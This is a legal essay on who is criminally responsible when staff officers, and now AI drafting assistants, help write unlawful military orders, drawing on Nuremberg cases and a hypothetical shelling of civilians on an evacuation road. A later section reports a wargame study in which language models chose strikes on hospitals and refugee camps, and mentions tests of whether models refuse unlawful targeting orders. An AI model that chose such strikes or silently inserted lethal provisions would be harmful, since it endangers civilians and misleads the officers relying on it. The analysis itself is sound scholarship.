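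The staff officers at the OKW claimed they had carried out the wishes of Hitler, Keitel and General Jodl, the chief of its operations staff, all of whom were dead by then. The judges did not believe that three such busy men had supplied the details of so many orders. Several defendants had also testified that they sometimes changed what a superior wanted, to make an order more lawful or more humane. In a passage that the United Nations War Crimes Commission reproduces, the judges reasoned from this that officers with such power could also have used it for other ends, and that "they were not mere transcribers of orders".

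This remark implies that a mere transcriber would be innocent, but the judges did not make that a rule, and their treatment of Rudolf Lehmann shows how little protection such a rule might offer. Lehmann, who headed the OKW's legal department, crossed out a paragraph of the draft Commissar Order in May 1941 and replaced it with a sentence that kept courts martial out of the killings. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg called this an immaterial change in wording and found that he had no criminal connection with the order.

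By contrast, the judges held Lehmann responsible for part of the Commando Order of 1942, Hitler's instruction to kill captured raiders. They found no provision with which he had made it more vicious, but it was enough that he knew the order was criminal, suggested ways to make it look legal, and helped produce the final text. He knew it was criminal because he had read telegrams saying so from Admiral Canaris, the head of counterintelligence.

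The judges said that the offence lay in the "essential part" a staff officer plays in making a criminal order effective, and that they were not trying to measure how much of the order came from each man. An officer who only tidied the wording of an order he knew was to murder prisoners could therefore not count on being treated as a transcriber. A provision the judges could trace to a defendant mattered mainly as evidence of his state of mind, particularly what he knew.

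### Warlimont, Lehmann and the claim to have softened an order

General Walter Warlimont was Jodl's deputy. According to Jodl, Warlimont assigned the work of the operations staff, examined and signed its drafts, and sent them up. He received the army's draft of the Commissar Order, got Lehmann's amendments, and on 12 May 1941 submitted the result to Jodl with his own additions. The following month he signed the letter that distributed the finished order. The judges accepted that the idea of killing commissars was not his. They convicted him for his part in formulating the order and noted that his contributions had not softened it.

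The Commando Order shows how the courts worked out who had contributed what to an order. On 7 October 1942 Hitler announced on the radio that German troops would slaughter British sabotage troops like bandits. The next day Jodl apparently told Warlimont to turn the announcement into an order, and Warlimont gave his staff written instructions for the draft. Under these instructions, if the army needed to hold a captured raider, it was to hand him over afterwards to the SD, the security service of the SS. No raider was to go to a prisoner-of-war camp. Both points appeared in the order of 18 October.

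The US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg compared the radio speech, Warlimont's instructions and the order. The two provisions went beyond the speech. Warlimont said that Jodl had given him detailed directions, but his instructions only listed matters that the drafters "must" consider, so he did not seem to be passing on a dictated text. The judges concluded that the provisions came from Warlimont himself. They also disbelieved his claim that someone had told him to make the handwritten changes on one of the drafts. Warlimont argued that he was no longer responsible because Hitler had written the final version. The judges rejected this argument because Hitler had the staff's ideas in front of him and used some of them.

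A third order fixed how many people the army should shoot in reprisal for each German soldier killed. Warlimont claimed that somebody had rewritten page two of his draft without his knowledge. The judges noted that all three pages were in the same type, as he conceded, and that the paragraphs ran on from page two to page three. They could readily believe that Hitler had added a zero to the numbers, but they considered the draft illegal whatever figure it contained, even if Warlimont had left a blank for his superiors to fill in.

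Warlimont also said that he had worked against these orders. He claimed that he had sent the Commando Order through the lawyers and counterintelligence to sabotage it, but the judges pointed out that he had told his staff to prepare it quickly and had wanted the SD present at interrogations. He said that he had immediately taken steps to stop the use of the reprisal order throughout the armed forces. But he had also described his own position as negligible, and the judges observed that an officer in such a position could hardly nullify an OKW order. Claiming to have softened an order can damage a drafter's defense, because he has to admit that he influenced the result and can then no longer say that he only wrote down what others decided. Warlimont received a life sentence.

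Lehmann wrote a first draft of the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order on 28 April 1941, and Keitel later issued the fourth draft with a few minor changes. Lehmann had softened the order in some respects. The judges gave him credit for leaving out the inflammatory language of the army's version, and he had also dropped the words "or intend", which would have covered civilians who had not yet joined the guerrillas. But the army had wanted to leave doubtful cases to the courts, and Lehmann had the courts excluded from all of them because he feared that they would acquit people for lack of evidence and that Hitler would then criticise them for leniency. The judges called this one of the most vicious parts of the order, and thought it obvious that none of Hitler, Keitel or Jodl had suggested it. They sentenced Lehmann to seven years in prison.

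Getting a criminal order reduced did not clear a commander either. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) records the Hostages case, in which another American tribunal tried generals who had served mainly in the Balkans. General Hubert Lanz refused an order to shoot six or seven thousand Italian troops on the island of Cephalonia. Hitler's headquarters then limited the order to the officers, and Lanz argued for shooting only the guilty ones. The judges accepted that his protests had lowered the number of victims, but held that killing the smaller number was just as criminal.

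### The chiefs of staff whom the judges acquitted

The Hostages case ended in February 1948, eight months before the High Command judgment, and its defendants included two chiefs of staff, Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner. Von Geitner served the German commanding general in Serbia from July 1942. He initialed copies of orders for reprisal killings, and he signed some orders for the general when the general was away.

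In his closing speech, recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, von Geitner's lawyer argued that the initials meant only that the copy matched the order the general had given. He compared von Geitner with the tribunal's Secretary General, who certified copies of its verdicts and whom nobody would prosecute if a verdict turned out to be wrong. The lawyer also said that von Geitner had urged moderation on his general, including an amnesty for Serbs in 1943, but he was careful to present this as advice the general was free to ignore. He did not claim that von Geitner could stop orders, a power Warlimont later claimed to have.

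The judges acquitted von Geitner because they found no proof that he had taken a consenting part in illegal acts. They also gave weight to the nature of his post and his lack of authority to prevent the killings. Those reasons do not depend on the comparison with a certifying official, so the acquittal is weak support for the idea that initials never do more than certify a true copy.

The judges in the Hostages case gave similar reasons for acquitting Foertsch, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces. They found that he undoubtedly knew of unlawful killings, but that knowledge alone did not make him guilty, and that the prosecution had not proved any act from which they could infer criminal intent. His attempts to get some orders withdrawn and others softened counted in his favour. Defence lawyers in the High Command case cited these acquittals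 to argue for a general rule that the commander's responsibility clears his chief of staff. The judges in that case accepted the earlier findings on their facts but rejected the rule.

Field Marshal Wilhelm List, the senior commander in the Balkans, distributed Keitel's order of 16 September 1941, which called for shooting 100 prisoners for every German soldier killed and 50 for every one wounded. List himself had never signed an order to kill hostages. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, the judges held that an officer who distributes a criminal order is guilty if he "knew or should have known of its criminal character". They had proof that List knew, because he had opposed the order before sending it on. The Rome Statute's test for ordering is stricter than "should have known".

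### When the drafter is a machine

Suppose the plans officer on the ridge says that patrols should detain anyone who seems to be watching the position, and the drafting assistant turns this into a numbered task. It has done roughly what a transcriber does. Now suppose it writes that patrols will "eliminate suspected observers". It has supplied a provision that nobody gave it, much as Warlimont supplied the clause about the SD. A human drafter who did this knowingly would be guilty once the patrols began shooting farmers. The assistant cannot be, because it is not a person who can act in the knowledge that something is criminal. (An officer who prompts it to write such a line is in a different position, since the judges' rule already covered drafting through subordinates.)

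The Nuremberg judges convicted each man for his own acts rather than sharing out a fixed amount of blame, and they refused to convict von Leeb merely because he was in command. Their judgments therefore do not support the conclusion that the drafter's guilt must fall on the signing officer, who is likewise responsible for what he did and what he knew. If he reads "eliminate suspected observers" and sends it to the battalions unchanged, he is very close to von Leeb, who passed on an order about suspects without saying whom the troops could shoot. A sentence limiting fire to people taking part in the fighting would be the kind of safeguard that von Leeb left out. If the signing officer never read the line, von Leeb's case is much less help to a prosecutor, because von Leeb knew his order well enough to disapprove of it.

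The signing officer also loses an excuse that field commanders had at Nuremberg. Unless they knew otherwise, they could presume that someone had properly settled the legality of a superior's order before it was issued. A brigade commander can still presume this about text that accurately repeats the division's order, but not about anything the assistant added, because no superior has vouched for those words.

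The presumption about signatures "for" the commander supports both the order's authority and the inference that he wanted it. AI drafting leaves the authority unchanged, because the battalions still have to obey the order, but it weakens the inference. The judges could presume that the order represented the commander's will because a chief of staff normally knew what his general wanted and kept him informed. If an AI assistant writes the text and a delegate signs it without reading it, there may be no one at the headquarters who ever wanted the patrols to shoot suspects. The commander can repudiate the order only after somebody tells him what is in it.

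Like Lehmann, an officer who strikes out one bad provision and knowingly leaves another deserves credit for the removal but is still answerable for what he left in. His edit proves less than Warlimont's did, though. The judges used Warlimont's changes to show that he had a say in the order's contents. A signing officer clearly has that say, so his edit shows mainly that he was paying attention to that part of the order.

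The comparison between human and AI drafters is weakest on the question of intent. The judges' rule about drafters applies when the idea behind an order is criminal. The Commissar Order was an instruction to murder prisoners, and the men who worked on it knew that. Most of the errors at Fort Polk were mistakes in a lawful plan, such as a wrong unit designation or a misplaced phase line. A human staff officer who made such a mistake would not have been guilty under the High Command judgment, so replacing him with a machine does not remove a guilty drafter.

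The Nuremberg judges also had extensive written evidence. The Commando Order took ten days to prepare and passed through several offices, which left behind drafts, telegrams and initials. In 1944 Warlimont was helping to plan how the authorities would treat the lynching of captured Allied airmen. When a diplomat objected that airmen in army custody had the legal status of prisoners of war, Warlimont wrote in the margin that separating them from the other prisoners would prevent them from having that status. His note leaves little doubt about what he wanted. An AI assistant's draft contains no comparable evidence of intent, and if the officers who handle it make no marks on it, a court has only the finished text and a signature.

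An AI assistant might add to an order a provision that would be criminal if a person had written it knowingly, and the order might go out before anyone notices. The judges at Nuremberg never had to decide a case like this. The closest they came was their remark that Woehler should have corrected any error in his order, but they convicted him because they did not believe there was an error.

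## Is the officer to blame for a machine's error that went unnoticed?

Most of the men convicted at Nuremberg knew what their orders contained, but an officer who signs an order drafted by AI may not know that the AI included a harmful line.

A division expects several thousand civilians to leave a town by a single road, and its order forbids all fire on that road from 0600 to 1800. A brigade's AI drafting assistant copies the restriction into the brigade's order but gives the hours as 0600 to 0800. The brigade commander signs the order. At 1000 an observer in one of the brigade's battalions sees a line of vehicles on the road, takes them for an enemy column and calls for artillery. The shells kill families leaving the town.

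The wrong hour lifted a prohibition ten hours early. It also misinformed the battalion, since anyone who read the order would conclude that the civilians had finished using the road by 0800. But the order did not direct anyone to fire at civilians, and after 0800 the battalion still had to satisfy itself that the vehicles were a military target.

### The battalion's honest mistake

The observer and the gunners believed that they were shelling enemy vehicles, so they did not mean to attack civilians and committed no war crime under the Rome Statute. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, explains that when a person relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the mens rea that the crime requires. In the road case, the drafting assistant has no state of mind and the battalion had no criminal intent, so the signing officer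 is the only remaining person who might have had the required mens rea.

As with the shelled school, the battalion's innocence weakens charges of ordering and superior responsibility. The prosecutor can still charge the signing officer with committing the crime through the gunners, but that requires the officer himself to have had the intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute did not expressly provide for committing a crime through another person, so a prosecutor there would have had to argue that an officer can order a crime that nobody knowingly carried out.

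The analysis would change if the observer had seen mattresses tied to the roofs and children at the windows and called for fire anyway, because a subordinate would then have committed a crime. The prosecutor would still have to show what the brigade commander knew about it.

### Five officers who might have signed

If the brigade commander saw the change and wanted it, whether he committed a war crime depends on his reasons. If he wanted the families dead, or knew that the battalion would shell them in the ordinary course of events, he committed the crime through the gunners, and it is no defence that a machine proposed the hours. If he expected enemy armour on the road and believed that the civilians would be gone by eight, he is not a war criminal, but he still knowingly disobeyed the division's order. A brigade may tighten a restriction from above but may not loosen it, and Article 92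 of the American military code punishes disobedience of a lawful order as well as dereliction.

Another commander saw the change and let it pass. He may have assumed that the division had amended the hours, which is an honest mistake of fact, though he should have asked. Or he may have seen the danger but not wanted to delay the order. He was then aware of a risk, but the Rome Statute requires awareness that the harm will happen, and when he signed he could not know that the battalion would see anything on the road worth shelling. The Yugoslavia tribunal's "substantial likelihood" standard is easier to meet, but the likelihood must be of a crime, and an honest mistake by gunners is not a crime.

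This commander might also argue that he merely failed to correct somebody else's text. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains why that would matter legally. Liability for omissions seems to cover only crimes defined by a result, such as the grave breaches in Additional Protocol I, which require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct. The commander's argument fails here because signing an order is an act.

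A commander who knew that the tool had garbled times twice that week, and did not check, knew there was a risk of error, but not necessarily a risk that civilians would die. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one draft in twenty contains a wrong time, that one wrong time in ten falls in a restriction on fire, and that half of those loosen the restriction. The chance that a given order wrongly permits fire is then one in four hundred. The chance that it kills civilians is lower still, because civilians would have to be nearby and the battalion would need a reason to shoot. A court could hardly call this a substantial likelihood of a crime, but it could easily call it neglect, because the commander had been warned and could have removed the risk by comparing one line in two documents.

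The commander who read the draft carefully and missed the error has the best defence. "0600 to 0800" is in the right format and looks like a sensible period for an evacuation, and nothing in the brigade's order shows that it is wrong. Whether he was derelict depends on whether he had a duty to compare it with the division's order himself or could leave that to a validator. If he did compare them and missed the discrepancy, he may have made the kind of honest error that the law on dereliction tolerates.

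The commander who never opened the file, like the officer who left the report about the school unread, is guilty of dereliction but not of ordering a crime. This result is uncomfortable because a commander who noticed the tool's errors comes closer to criminal liability than one who signed the order without reading it. A court could narrow the difference if it found that the commander left the file unopened because he suspected what was in it.

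| Ground | Wanted the change | Let it pass | Knew of garbled times | Read with care | Never opened the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering (Rome Statute) | Doubtful, since the gunners committed no crime | No | No | No | No |
| Ordering (Yugoslavia tribunal) | Arguable, if he meant families to die | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Committing through another person (Rome Statute) | Yes, if he meant or knew that shells would hit families | Only if he knew that shells would hit families | No | No | No |
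| Superior responsibility (either court) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reckless attack on civilians (disputed) | Yes, if he saw the risk to civilians | Yes, if he saw the risk to civilians | Arguable | No | No, unless he suspected an error |
| Dereliction (US) or negligent performance of duty (UK) | Yes, and disobedience too | Yes | Yes | Only if he had to compare the two orders | Yes |
| Relief or reprimand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes |

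The officer is not liable under superior responsibility in any column because the battalion committed no crime. The row on reckless attacks depends on a court treating the signing officer as having launched the attack, which is open to argument when the battalion chose the target.

### Judging a commander by what he could know

The law of targeting applies the reasonable commander standard, which requires a commander to act reasonably on the information available when he decides. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, show that this standard is part of all the main rules on attacks: telling civilians from combatants, weighing expected civilian harm against military gain, and taking feasible precautions. They trace it to the trial of General Lothar Rendulic before the Hostages tribunal.

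In the autumn of 1944 Rendulic retreated from Finland into northern Norway. Expecting Soviet troops to follow, he had the population removed and had houses and anything else that could shelter or supply an army destroyed. The pursuit never came. The judges thought, with hindsight, that the destruction had not been necessary, but they acquitted him of this charge because he could honestly have concluded that it was necessary from the situation as it appeared to him. Under what lawyers now call the Rendulic rule, a court judges a commander's decision by the facts as he saw them at the time and not by how things turned out.

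The rule helps the careful reader, but it fits the road case less well than it seems to. Rendulic was wrong about an enemy army's intentions, which he had no means of checking, while the brigade commander was wrong about a sentence in a document that his own headquarters had on file. That difference matters under the test for excessive civilian harm in the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces around Sarajevo. As Trabucco and Larsen quote it, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". The correct hours were available in the file, and a commander who never opened it made no use of them.

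*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria. Allied Syrian forces under attack by Islamic State had asked for air support, and the American ground commander authorised the strike after people wrongly confirmed that there were no civilians in the area. An analyst watching wrote on a secure chat that they had just bombed fifty women and children. US Central Command later counted four civilians among the dead, left another sixty people unclassified, and concluded that the bombing was lawful and any civilian deaths accidental. If that reasoning is right, a commander who relies on a false "clear after 0800" is probably safe too, as long as he has no reason to doubt it.

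If an officer fails the reasonable commander standard, the attack can be unlawful and his state may have to answer for it. That failure alone does not make him a criminal, because the Rome Statute contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that a commander could not escape culpability by blaming Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets, because people at several levels authorise each target. This rightly rejects the excuse "the machine told me to", but it does not address the commander who authorised something without noticing what it was, since a duty to verify is not proof of a guilty mind.

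### When relying on a machine draft is reasonable

Commanders have always relied on text they did not check themselves, and no brigade could function otherwise. But Trabucco and Larsen hold that if an AI decision-support tool consistently produces errors, the commander has a duty to disregard its output, even if his superiors have told him to use it. They also hold that he must stop using the tool as soon as he has reasonable doubts about its reliability.

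If the tool garbled two clock times in a week, somebody would have to check the times it wrote. The brigade would probably not have to stop using it, especially if it had written two hundred other times correctly. A warning about one kind of error makes it unreasonable to rely on the tool for that kind of content, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the order.

Trabucco and Larsen also worry that commanders cannot trace how an AI system reached a conclusion. This matters more for a march time or an implied task that the assistant inferred than for the error about the road, because the division's order shows that the assistant should have written 1800 instead of 0800. A commander can therefore reasonably rely on the tool for layout and wording, where mistakes rarely hurt anyone, and for a copied restriction once a person has checked it against the source. The commander needs more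 than that check before relying on an inference that decides where people fire or move.

The officer also has to know something about the tool. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. Jenks and Roff add in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the peers who judge an officer cannot assess whether he behaved reasonably unless officers share a common training in such systems. They also argue that "should have known" becomes an impossible test for commanders when nobody can keep track of an autonomous system, but this argument does not concern orders that an officer can read.

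Armies have been slow to turn the standard into instructions. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, published an article about an officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system. Its author accepts that the reasonable commander test still applies but finds nothing in published Australian doctrine that tells the officer how to meet it. He proposes, among other things, a short list of questions for the legal officer to ask. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence that the headquarters holds independently of the AI. In the case of the road, the equivalent question would be whether anybody had checked the hours against a document that the assistant did not write. A brigade with twenty-three hours to produce an order would have time to ask that question and would find it hard to justify not asking it.

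### The dispute over recklessness

Some of the five commanders consciously ran a risk. The law of armed conflict is relatively unsettled on whether doing so can make an officer a war criminal. Common-law lawyers discuss such risk-taking as recklessness, and civil-law lawyers as dolus eventualis, which means foreseeing a harm as possible and accepting it. The two concepts are not identical, but lawyers debating the question usually treat them together.

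An officer who misses a machine's error does not appear to be criminally liable at the International Criminal Court. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding liability based on foreseeing or accepting a risk, and cites the court's refusal to impose such liability in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

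The argument that recklessness is enough for a war crime rests mostly on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Rome Statute. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary rules states, in its discussion of Rule 156, that according to international case law war crimes can be committed intentionally or recklessly. Human Rights Watch took the same position in a letter to the US defense secretary about the Kunduz hospital. Hathaway and Khan find that international courts have not been entirely consistent, but that several have treated recklessness as criminal intent. On their reading, some but not all of the strikes that armies call mistakes could be war crimes under existing law.

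Cox (2021) disagrees in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*. Cox, who spent seven years as a legal adviser in the US Army, checked the authorities behind Rule 156. For its claim about recklessness, the ICRC study cites only the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in Delalić, which concerned the abuse of prisoners in a camp. The tribunal did hold in Galić that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, though not through mere negligence. But Cox calls this line of cases irreparably flawed and shows that the judges based the point on an earlier assertion by the ICRC, which makes the ICRC's reliance on the tribunal circular. He accepts recklessness only in specific, limited conditions, and he regards the judgments of international tribunals as a secondary source of customary law.

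The circularity is a serious weakness in Rule 156. It shows that supporters of recklessness have less evidence than it appears from their footnotes, but not that states have rejected recklessness. Cox is surely right about the stakes, since a general rule of recklessness would turn many accidents into war crimes that any capable state could prosecute.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, considers attacks in which a semi-autonomous weapon or an AI tool helps choose the target and may hit civilians without anyone intending it. She argues that courts should interpret the crime of attacking civilians to cover a person who knowingly accepts that risk, because a stricter test of intent misses what is wrong with his conduct.

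Bo also concedes that this would help only in specific circumstances. In most cases where people and machines work together, she thinks even dolus eventualis would be too demanding, because AI changes what the people involved can notice and understand. The road case supports her view. A recklessness standard would cover the commander who saw the danger and let the hours stand, and might cover the one who knew about the garbled times. It would not cover the commander who read carefully or the one who never opened the file, although these are the cases where the error truly went unnoticed.

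Kevin Jon Heller, a historian of the Nuremberg tribunals, doubts that machines create a special problem. In a 2023 article on autonomous weapons, he points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and that people have always made such mistakes. He thinks a gap in accountability is worrying only if machines widen it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that calling these errors "mistakes" often hides failures built into the way an army chooses targets. She expects the law to move away from direct intent towards what a person knew and what risks they could foresee, but when she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system.

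In the same reply, Bo warns that courts may blame the wrong person. She cites research on aviation, where investigators kept blaming pilots as control passed to automated systems. This warning is hard to reconcile with her earlier proposal, at least for written orders. A lower threshold would first expose the officer who signed the order to liability, although he may have had the least to do with the wrong hour. Hathaway, who alone wrote the reform proposals in her article with Khan, argues that more criminal liability for individuals would not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would rather press states to correct those systems. Punishing individuals and correcting systems are compatible aims, but only the second would stop the assistant from getting next week's times wrong.

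American prosecutors could avoid most of this argument because their military code punishes killing by culpable negligence as involuntary manslaughter, whether or not it is a war crime. They did not bring that charge after Kunduz. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) judges the killings there reckless or negligent but not intentional. It also quotes John Sifton of Human Rights Watch, who called the absence of any charges "simply put, inexplicable".

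### How foreseeable is a wrong draft?

Whether the signing officer acted reasonably or recklessly depends on how likely an error was and whether the officer could have known how likely it was. Most of the public evidence on language models and the laws of war concerns a different failure, in which a model chooses an unlawful target.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models play out an air war. In each run, one model played all six fictional nations in a fourteen-turn crisis. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three of thirty actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran the simulation thirty times with each of three models, with ten runs set in each of the South China Sea,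 Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

All three models struck civilian targets:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 |

How often they did so varied little by region but changed over time. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilian casualties a strike on each civilian or dual-use target would cause. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A headquarters that keeps revising its plans with the same tool might want to watch for a similar rise.

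The percentages sound worse than they are because they count whole runs, not individual choices. Six nations taking three actions a turn for fourteen turns could make 252 choices, so LLaMA-3.1's average is a little over one percent of the possible choices. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison and does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Still, the study shows that the choice of model matters, so an army that knew its tool had done badly in such a test would find it harder to call an unlawful proposal unforeseeable.

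It reveals almost nothing about the road, however, because the assistant there copied a number wrongly and did not choose to attack civilians. Drinkall also describes a test by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models unlawful targeting orders to see whether they would refuse, and he argues that refusing obvious violations is not enough. A model that refused every unlawful order could still get an hour wrong and write "0600 to 0800", because a two-hour ban on fire is lawful.

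The errors at Fort Polk, such as miscalculated march times and invented control measures, are more relevant, but the captains gave no error rate. A useful test would be to give the drafting assistant several hundred division orders, count how often a time, place or limit changed in the brigade's order, and have staff officers do the same work by hand. Without the officers' error rate, the assistant's would be hard to interpret. Bo makes a similar point about targeting: there is no agreement on how many errors a system may make, and there are few statistics on how many errors people make. She adds that an error rate measured on one set of data may not hold in new circumstances, which arise daily in war.

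Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence about a drafting assistant is probably what the headquarters has seen it do. The commander who knew about the garbled times had some of that evidence, but he also needed to know the total number of times of day the tool had written in orders that week. Two errors in six would have made the next one easy to foresee. If there had been six hundred, his lawyer could argue that it was hard to foresee, though the commander would still have to explain why he did not check the hours on a road full of civilians.

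## Who besides the signing officer can be held responsible?

After the shelling on the road, the observer and the gunners are innocent of any war crime, and so are most of the commanders who might have signed the order. Lawyers call this an accountability gap. An AI system helps cause deaths that would have been criminal if someone had intended them, but no person has the state of mind that a crime requires. One way to close the gap is to treat the AI system as the commander's subordinate, so that he is responsible for it as he would be for a soldier.

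### The proposal for digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) make this case in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, using reports about Gospel and Lavender, two systems that helped the Israeli military find targets in Gaza. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. Human analysts still had to approve its recommendations, but Scharf and Bazzy argue that the analysts' control was often nominal.

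If courts treated an AI system as a "digital subordinate", prosecutors could apply the lower "should have known" standard of superior responsibility to the commander who relied on the system, instead of having to prove intent and knowledge.

The commander would owe much the same duties for the AI system as for soldiers. Training the system would mean designing it to follow the law of war, testing it and correcting its errors. Preventing crimes would mean monitoring it and being able to override it. Scharf and Bazzy would punish the people responsible for the machine rather than discipline the machine itself, which is not sentient. They also hold that a commander must look for information about a system's faults and may not accept its recommendations blindly.

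In the case of the order about the road, the commander who never opened the file is derelict under current law but not a war criminal. But if the drafting assistant were his subordinate, a prosecutor could argue that he should have known it garbled times and that he did nothing about it.

Scharf and Bazzy also treat people far from the battlefield as commanders. They argue that developers, procurement officers and operators are each a "de facto commander" because each controls a different layer of the system. In their view, a developer who picks the training data and the threshold for flagging someone has made part of the targeting decision before any officer sees the result.

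They also propose treating the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and holding people who knowingly contributed to its use responsible as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, whom the International Criminal Court convicted as an accessory in 2014 because he had supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. They read the judgment as punishing conscious participation in a system with foreseeable violent results.

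Katanga's case is a weak precedent for holding people besides the signing officer responsible. The judges convicted him under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers contributing to a crime committed by a group acting with a common purpose, and the fighters he helped had such a purpose. A brigade staff trying to keep civilians safe on a road has no criminal purpose to which anyone could contribute. The judges also interpreted intent strictly, requiring that the accused find it almost impossible to imagine that the result will not follow.

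### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects treating a weapon as a commander's subordinate. She writes about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, but her reasons apply at least as well to a program that writes text. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) disagree in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, arguing that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" his relationship with his soldiers.

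Both articles start from the test of effective control. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the International Criminal Court listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, make sure forces follow them, deploy and withdraw those forces, and promote or discipline their members. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of these signs fit a machine, because a commander can instruct it, limit its area of operation, monitor it and take it out of service. Spadaro points out that officers make the same decisions about every weapon they own, yet people propose calling a weapon a subordinate only when it is autonomous. Promotion, discipline and a shared ideology, also on the court's list, make sense only for people.

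Superior responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine could have knowledge in the legal sense, since it can register circumstances and its code can fix the consequences of an attack in advance. But they prefer to define the subordinate's crime as the wrongful act itself, so that the machine needs no state of mind. If a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, the soldier may escape conviction, but they hold that a commander who could have stopped him is still responsible. They add that a commander has to prevent crimes before they happen, when nobody can yet establish what the perpetrator was thinking.

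Spadaro replies that impairment excuses a soldier only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent. She sees no convincing reason to stop requiring a complete crime, including its mental element.

Buchan and Tsagourias also disagree with Spadaro about punishment. The judges in Bemba's trial defined "repress" with words such as "subdue" and "restrain", so Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a commander can repress a machine's crimes by correcting its code or withdrawing it. But a commander's duties also include reporting crimes to the authorities, and no prosecutor can charge a machine. Effective control means being able to carry out those duties, so Spadaro concludes that a commander who can neither punish the machine nor report it for prosecution lacks effective control over it in the legal sense.

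Spadaro gives the better account of current law. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument is more persuasive if superior responsibility punishes a commander for neglecting his own duty, as some judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held. They acknowledge that the Rome Statute instead makes a commander responsible "for" his subordinates' crimes.

Their argument also proves more than they need. If a wrongful act without a guilty mind is enough, the gunners who honestly mistook the families for an enemy column have already committed one. The brigade commander could then be guilty as their superior because he should have known that his order was wrong, even if the drafting assistant is not a subordinate. That would turn many honest mistakes in war into crimes by commanders.

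Calling the assistant a subordinate might not be enough even under their definition. The assistant only wrote "0800" where the division had written "1800", and the harm came when people relied on that text, whereas a cyber weapon that disables a hospital's network carries out the attack itself.

### The dispute over whether a gap exists

Other writers doubt that AI has fundamentally changed the moral structure of war. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of technologies, including long-range artillery and strategic bombing, that have distanced those who use force from those who suffer it. On this view, AI speeds up an existing trend.

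A related argument relies on command accountability, which Spadaro distinguishes from superior responsibility because it covers administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal liability. Its supporters hold that a commander already answers to his superiors for every weapon, tactic and system his forces use. On this view, a machine's error leaves no gap in accountability, because the commander decided to use the machine.

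An army can hold the brigade commander professionally responsible by relieving him of command, whether or not it can prove what he knew. But this does not settle whether he is criminally guilty, and relatives of the dead may not accept a reprimand as a substitute for a conviction.

Bo accepts that the gap in criminal guilt is older than AI, but fears AI will widen it. She quotes Hathaway and Khan on how responsibility can disappear in an ordinary air strike. The analyst who estimated the civilian casualties thinks the commander pressed him for an unrealistic number, while the commander thinks he acted on good information. Using an AI system also involves the people who built, trained and tested it, any of whom can blame someone else too.

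Whether an AI counts as a subordinate matters less for written orders because a person has signed them. An autonomous weapon may attack something that no person chose, so lawyers need a theory that connects the attack to somebody. The order about the road is already the signing officer's own, whoever or whatever drafted it. Prosecutors still need to prove what he knew, and calling the drafting assistant a subordinate doesn't help them do that. The label would matter only because it brings in the "should have known" standard. The underlying disagreement is whether negligence should be enough to convict an officer of a war crime, and lawyers could argue about that without deciding whether the AI is a subordinate.

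### The staff officer who prompted the tool

Most of the people who could share the blame with the signing officer work in the same headquarters, including the person who gave the AI drafting assistant its instructions and source documents.

Suppose a captain uploads an outdated version of the division's order, in which the road restriction does end at 0800, and the assistant copies it accurately. The brigade's order is as wrong as if the assistant had garbled the time, but the error is the captain's. He has not committed a war crime, since he intended the order to give the correct hours. He may be guilty of dereliction if he had a duty to check which version was current.

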